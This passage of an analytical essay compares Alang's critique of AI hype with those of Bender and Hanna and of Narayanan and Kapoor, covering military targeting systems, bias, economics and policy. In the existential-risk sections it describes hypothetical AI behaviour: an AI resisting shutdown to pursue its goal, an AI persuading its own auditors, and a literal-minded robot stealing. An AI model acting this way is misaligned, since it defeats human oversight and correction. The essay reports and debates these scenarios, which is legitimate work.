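Alang describes a cycle in which technology companies profit from a problem they helped cause. Digital technology produces more information than anyone can sort through, AI adds masses of low-quality text to it, and people then need AI to find what they want. He writes that whether the cycle seems vicious or virtuous probably depends on "whether you stand to gain".

Companies that sell AI also supply many of the forecasts about it. Days after the essay came out, BNN Bloomberg's *Generative AI could add $187 billion to Canada's economy by 2030* (2024) reported on a study that the consulting firm Accenture had conducted for Microsoft. Barry promoted the study's prediction that generative AI would raise Canada's labour productivity by about 8 percent by the end of the decade.

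Hong and colleagues observed that AI's economic impact has so far lagged behind its benchmark scores, but that may just be because it is early. Altman had thought such a lag possible, and GDP is a poor measure of benefits such as a cancer found sooner. Andreessen cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of a technology keep only about 2 percent of the value it produces, with the rest going to society. If AI follows that pattern, the public will eventually gain far more than the companies, but an average over past technologies doesn't show that it will, or how evenly the public's share will be spread.

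### Handing decisions to software

Alang thinks the main danger of AI is that people will believe too much in its intelligence. If they assume that software is intelligent, he argues, they will "outsource an array of social and political functions" to it and bring the technology industry's values into those functions. An engineer can ask whether AI can drive a car, but he thinks people must decide for themselves whether a city should allow self-driving cars or have fewer cars altogether.

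Alang's everyday example is bias. Algorithms already help to set credit scores and screen job applicants, and they have reproduced racial prejudice because they learn from past decisions. Alang concludes that accounting for past prejudice seems to be beyond AI. That is too pessimistic, at least in medicine. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and found no systematic differences between demographic groups. The system did need recalibrating when the researchers tried it at new sites, so someone has to keep checking it. Hiring systems are also harder to test, because there is no way to confirm who deserved a job that compares to confirming a cancer with a biopsy.

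Alang's gravest example is Lavender, an Israeli system that reportedly marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Journalist Yuval Abraham revealed it in +972 Magazine. In an extract published in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), a source says people often acted only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just enough to check that it was male. The Israeli military disputed this account, telling The Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, as Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports. The White House said it had not verified the story, according to Dawn's *US looking at report that Israel used AI to identify bombing targets*.

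Alang mentions neither the denial nor the lack of verification. He also says that Lavender provided its targets' locations, including their homes. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, +972 reported that a separate system, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted the military when targets returned home.

If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender is strong evidence that handing decisions over to software is dangerous, but weaker evidence for Alang's explanation. The army reportedly approved using Lavender's lists without requiring thorough checks, and had a permissive policy on civilian casualties. Commanders who want many targets quickly can rely on software without believing it is intelligent.

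The 2026 war with Iran has produced a similar dispute. On February 28, two American missiles hit a school in Minab and killed at least 123 children. Officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence and satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI, according to a Bloomberg investigation that Erfan (2026) summarizes in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Chennamkulath (2026) explains in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* that the site had changed, but nobody had adequately updated the military's record of it.

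Maven, the military's AI targeting system, had recommended the school as a target, according to Bloomberg's reporting in EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. Even if he is right, that doesn't answer Alang, because people reportedly approved Lavender's targets too. A person's approval matters only if they had enough time and information to reject the target.

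After the deadly strike on a school in Iran, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This looks like solutionism, though software that spots an out-of-date record could prevent this mistake. But Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, found no evidence that early American use of military AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

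### Existential risk

Alang spends much less time on existential risk, the risk that humanity is destroyed or permanently loses control of its future. He summarizes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* through its best-known example, an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. People might switch the AI off or use resources it needs, so it treats them as obstacles. Alang later writes that the threat "isn't really" a machine that offhandedly kills humanity, and moves on to his own concern.

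Alang's claim that AI has no desires doesn't answer Bostrom. The paper-clip machine needs only a goal and enough ability to predict that being switched off would prevent it from reaching that goal, not desires in the human sense. The existence of biased hiring software also doesn't make the danger Bostrom describes less likely.

Alang's own essay contains a better reply to Bostrom's fear. If intelligence can't overcome entrenched interests or shortages of money, then even a superintelligent machine might have trouble taking over the world. But the persuasion experiments weaken that reply. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people responsible for auditing it. Alang's fear and Bostrom's may be connected, since a society that hands its decisions to software would find it harder to take them back.

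Altman told Stanford that he took both subtle and catastrophic dangers seriously but worried more about the subtle ones because people were more likely to overlook them. His view is a more defensible version of Alang's position. Andreessen, oddly, agrees with Alang here, since he lists "existential risk" among the ideas he wants to defeat.

### AI as a substitute God

The essay's title comes from Alang's explanation of why people want to believe in AI. He begins with Arthur C. Clarke's story "The Nine Billion Names of God", in which Tibetan monks believe the universe will end once they have written down every name of God. The work would take 15,000 years by hand, so they hire two engineers with a computer, which finishes in three months. As the engineers ride away, the stars begin to go out.

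Alang reads the computer in Clarke's story as a shortcut to ultimate meaning. He thinks the monks' slow work was itself an act of faith, and that by making it efficient they destroyed what sustained them. But the story is an odd choice for an essay about a false god, because the monks turn out to be right and the computer does what they hoped.

Alang draws the psychological part of his argument from Todd McGowan, a University of Vermont professor who works on film and psychoanalysis. McGowan uses the French psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan's idea of the "subject supposed to know", a figure whom people assume to hold the truth. Teachers, clergy and experts used to fill this role. Alang argues that people look for a replacement as they lose trust in these figures and the internet makes facts harder to agree on. AI seems to offer an "impossibly logical mind" that stands above the disagreement. He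 sees the same wish in a technology investor who expects superintelligence to save humanity and in an army that lets software pick its targets.

Andreessen's language fits this account closely. He says he is "here to bring the good news", calls AI "our Philosopher's Stone" and ends with a list of patron saints. But he is a poor guide to what ordinary users want. Many people ask a chatbot a question because it is quick and usually helpful, just as they once used a search engine, and Alang offers no evidence that they want anything more.

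People can also trust AI too much without treating it as a God. In the persuasion experiments, AI lost its advantage over coached debaters when the researchers limited it to human-length messages at human speed. That advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it could make. This explanation is more ordinary than Lacan's, and it suggests a more practical remedy, which is to check the claims.

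## How does his critique differ from those of other AI hype critics?

Many other writers think companies oversell AI, but they disagree about how much it can do and how governments should respond. Alang's main idea is that Silicon Valley has treated technology as the answer to everything, and he credits Evgeny Morozov, who coined "tech solutionism", with being among the first to notice this.

The harshest critics here are Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who once worked on Google's Ethical AI team. They mean the title of their book, *The AI Con* (2025), literally. Karen Hao, whose *Empire of AI* came out the same year, endorsed their book on its cover.

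Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a milder view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy over decades.

| | Alang | Bender and Hanna | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable is AI? | Good with patterns, but has no will or desires | Useful for some narrow tasks; chatbots only seem to reason | Powerful and improving, but slow to change the economy |
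| Who or what drives the hype? | Companies that profit, and people who want an authority | Companies and investors who profit, and fear of missing out | Largely tests that say little about real work |
| Is existential risk a distraction? | It isn't the main threat | Yes, it hides present harms | It is speculative, and some remedies would backfire |
| What should people do? | Decide politically where AI belongs | Regulate, bargain, refuse and ridicule | Prepare society to withstand harm |

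### How capable is AI?

Bender and Hanna call "AI" a marketing term for several unrelated kinds of automation, such as programs that recommend films, transcribe speech, help decide who gets bail or write text. They argue that when companies give all of these one name, people who are impressed by a chatbot become more willing to accept software that allocates welfare benefits. They do approve of some well-tested uses, including spell-checkers and software that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need attention.

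Bender and Hanna say in *Beyond the Hype*, a summary of their book, that chatbots rely on a "parlor trick". People understand language by guessing what the speaker meant, so they imagine a mind behind a chatbot's text too. Robin Zebrowski told Alang almost the same thing. Another of his interviewees, Leif Weatherby of New York University, said AI models are hard to understand because they process more permutations of data than anyone can follow. Alang took this to mean that there is no mysterious mind inside them.

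But Alang also likens human thought to AI's recombination, and Bender and Hanna treat that kind of comparison as one of the field's oldest sales pitches. In 1956 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, described human beings as very complicated machines. Bender and Hanna say this claim was useful for winning Cold War money because it implied that electronic circuits could replace people in military and industrial work. Their hero is Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the 1960s chatbot ELIZA. It mostly turned users' statements into questions, and he was alarmed by how readily people treated it as though it had a mind.

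This history shows why people seeking funds would like the comparison, but it doesn't show that the comparison is false. The parlor trick also explains only cases where a human reader supplies the meaning by imagining a mind behind the text, so it doesn't explain why OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture passed a check by software. In late 2024, Bender and Hanna listed the claim that AI was about to do science as an example of hype, but at least in mathematics it has come true. The phrase "stochastic parrots" in Aaronson's ironic headline comes from a paper Bender co-wrote.

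Alang clearly grants AI more importance than some other critics of AI hype do. In the essay he mentions technologies, such as the printing press and the internet, that "re-render" the world and change how people see themselves, and he thinks AI is probably another. This doesn't set him apart from Narayanan and Kapoor, who say in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they are not AI sceptics. They say their expectations for AI's effect on labour are toward the aggressive end of what economists predict.

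Narayanan and Kapoor's main contribution is to explain why a capable technology can change so little for so long. After researchers invent a method, it takes time for companies to build products with it, for people to learn to use them, and for organizations to change how they work. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they write that electric power barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Similarly, 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

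Alang blames slow progress on "us", while Narayanan and Kapoor specify which people and which habits, making their version easier to test. They also have a better argument against the idea of intelligence as a dial. They say what matters is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, which people have gained through tools and knowledge while their biology barely changed. They therefore expect people working with AI to keep up with AI acting alone on most tasks.

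Alang also differs from Narayanan and Kapoor in how he explains Gemini's images of racially diverse Nazis. He blames AI's trouble with past prejudice, while they point to Google's apparent failure to test the image generator on historical figures. Their explanation is more hopeful, because a company can fix its testing, but it doesn't rule out Alang's, since Google made the mistake while trying to correct a real bias.

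Their theory has its own weakness, because few events could count against it. They write in AI as Normal Technology that neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. This is consistent with their prediction that AI's effects will be slow even if the technology improves quickly. But they had also argued that benchmarks mostly measure easily graded tasks, and scores have risen steeply on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects. AI could still fail too unpredictably for employers to rely on it. Narayanan and Kapoor have since worked on that problem, and the Berkman Klein Center's *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes their proposal, with several co-authors, to measure reliability separately from accuracy.

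They admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if AI begins to improve itself. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to that. METR's experiment with AI training code is a long way from AI improving itself without people, but it makes that view harder to defend.

### Who gains, and why people believe the hype

Bender and Hanna examine AI funding more closely than Alang does. In 2012 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and two students auctioned a company with no product, and Google bought it for $44 million. By the second quarter of 2024, nearly half of all venture capital was going to AI and machine learning companies.

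Bender and Hanna also pay attention to employers, whom Alang mostly ignores. When Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, one of their fears was that studios would have a chatbot draft a script and then pay a writer the lower rate for a rewrite. Bender and Hanna point out that this can work even if the software doesn't do the job well, as long as its output is good enough to justify paying someone less to fix it. Alang predicted that AI would fill people's saved time with more work, but he didn't consider that it might also lower what they earn.

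Narayanan and Kapoor put more of the blame for hype on bad measurement than Alang does. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the bar exam, but the exam rewards knowledge of the law and is a poor measure of how well someone would prepare a legal filing. People who mistake such scores for readiness to do the job will expect too much of AI, even if nobody lies to them. This helps explain why some researchers with nothing to sell are enthusiastic, which the profit motive alone can't explain.

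Like Alang, Bender and Hanna explain why people want to believe AI hype as well as why companies spread it. They point to fear of missing out. Managers worry that competitors will overtake them, teachers that their students will be unprepared, and workers that they will look obsolete. Bender and Hanna also think the hype draws on a popular fantasy of sentient machines. Sam Altman appealed to this fantasy when he posted the word "her", the title of a film about a man and his talking operating system, before OpenAI demonstrated a voice assistant.

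Narayanan and Kapoor have a third explanation. In the 1990s people had years to get used to the internet while computers became cheaper. New AI features reach everyone at once, so people constantly have to decide whether to use them, and AI seems to be spreading faster than it is.

Alang's own contribution, the idea that AI stands in for lost authorities, is narrower. It might explain why someone would ask a chatbot what is true, but fear of missing out better explains why a company would buy 10,000 subscriptions. None of these critics offers survey evidence to show which motive matters most.

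### Is existential risk a distraction?

Unlike Bender and Hanna, Alang sets existential risk aside without accusing anyone of using it to mislead. Bender and Hanna describe a US Senate forum in late 2023 where Chuck Schumer asked participants for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90 percent. They call such talk a ruse that makes AI companies look powerful and hides the damage AI already does. In 2020, for instance, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his young daughters because facial recognition had wrongly matched his driver's licence photo to a frame of security video.

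Williams's arrest is a good reason to regulate facial recognition. But whether AI could destroy humanity doesn't depend on who benefits from the idea, and a government can work on both problems. Bender and Hanna make a stronger case when they object to numerical estimates of that risk. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that such estimates have no sound basis, since there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

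Narayanan and Kapoor also answer Nick Bostrom's paper-clip example directly, which Alang never does. They argue that if a robot were told to fetch paper clips from a shop as quickly as possible and took the order so literally that it stole them, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone let it run something important. They therefore call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its makers never intended, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that further research could settle the matter.

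The weak point is the assumption that organizations will demand good behaviour before they hand over important decisions. If the reports about Lavender are right, the Israeli army did not. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly exclude military AI from their argument, but their Knight First Amendment Institute essay does warn about the kind of safeguard the army used. It says that a person who has to approve every decision tends to become a "rubber stamp", the same words +972's source used. They would rely more on audits, continuous monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

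Their confidence also depends partly on a prediction that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The AI that beat champion debaters changed people's opinions about policy, which required no sacrifice from them. So the prediction hasn't failed, but it looks less likely to hold than it did in 2025.

### What should people do?

The critics want to protect different things, as their views on art show. Alang argues that people want art to learn how another person has experienced life, and that expecting AI to make art on its own misunderstands this. The experiment with translated novels gives him some support, since readers tended to favour whichever version they thought a human had written. Bender and Hanna worry more about illustrators and journalists losing work or pay. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that governments tax AI companies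 to fund the arts and journalism.

Alang has no comparable proposal. He insists that people should decide where AI belongs, but he doesn't say in his essay which laws or institutions would help them do it. Bender and Hanna call for regulation and for labour contracts that leave workers in control of their jobs. They also encourage people to refuse to use AI and to mock it, which can discredit a sales pitch but is a poor way to find out which products work.

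Narayanan and Kapoor offer the most detailed policy programme of the three. They want governments to protect whistleblowers, help hospitals and schools defend their computers, and require companies to report AI failures. They call this "resilience", meaning the ability to withstand harm wherever it comes from. The main alternative is to limit who can have powerful AI, which they think would concentrate power in a few companies and fail once a model leaked.

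The journalist Derek Thompson challenged them on this in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026). He accepted their view of the economy but thought AI's dangers might justify keeping some products off the market. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They agreed that criminals could misuse AI and that the transition would not be smooth, but argued that restrictions would gain little time because freely available models were only months behind the best ones. They added that the internet had also brought new kinds of attack, and people had defended against those with better software and rewards for finding flaws, without restricting access to computers.

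They also conceded that resilience requires competent, coordinated government, which the United States often lacks. This is close to Alang's point about political will.

Alang does more of his own reporting than these two pairs of critics. He visited Microsoft and interviewed several academics, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's essay analyzes existing research, and Bender and Hanna's opening chapter relies mainly on cases that others had already reported.

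Similar concerns have reached Canadian policy debate. In its AI strategy of June 2026, the federal government acknowledged that the public was sceptical but told Canadians they needed to "trust in its promise". The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a left-leaning think tank, responded with a guide for citizens and campaign groups. The guide calls AI's productivity benefits unproven, two years after Microsoft promoted a forecast of large gains for Canada. Its first principle is to distinguish between AI as a technology, an industry and an ideology, and Alang's essay is mostly about the ideology.

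The Centre is closer to Bender and Hanna on what AI can do. It calls language models "inherently unintelligent" and says they struggle with reasoning, which was a poor description of the best models by the end of 2026. But it also calls them transformative and, like Alang, thinks they raise deep questions about human thought. The Centre lists more than 60 policies for campaigners to consider, though it doesn't recommend any of them, while Alang has no programme.

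The Centre also wants to slow AI development, or pause the use of AI systems, until there is conclusive evidence that they are safe and effective in a given setting. The Swedish mammography trial shows that some uses could come close to meeting that standard. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably reject a general slowdown in development because they think regulators should focus on how people use AI. Alang's question about whether a city should allow self-driving cars is also about use.
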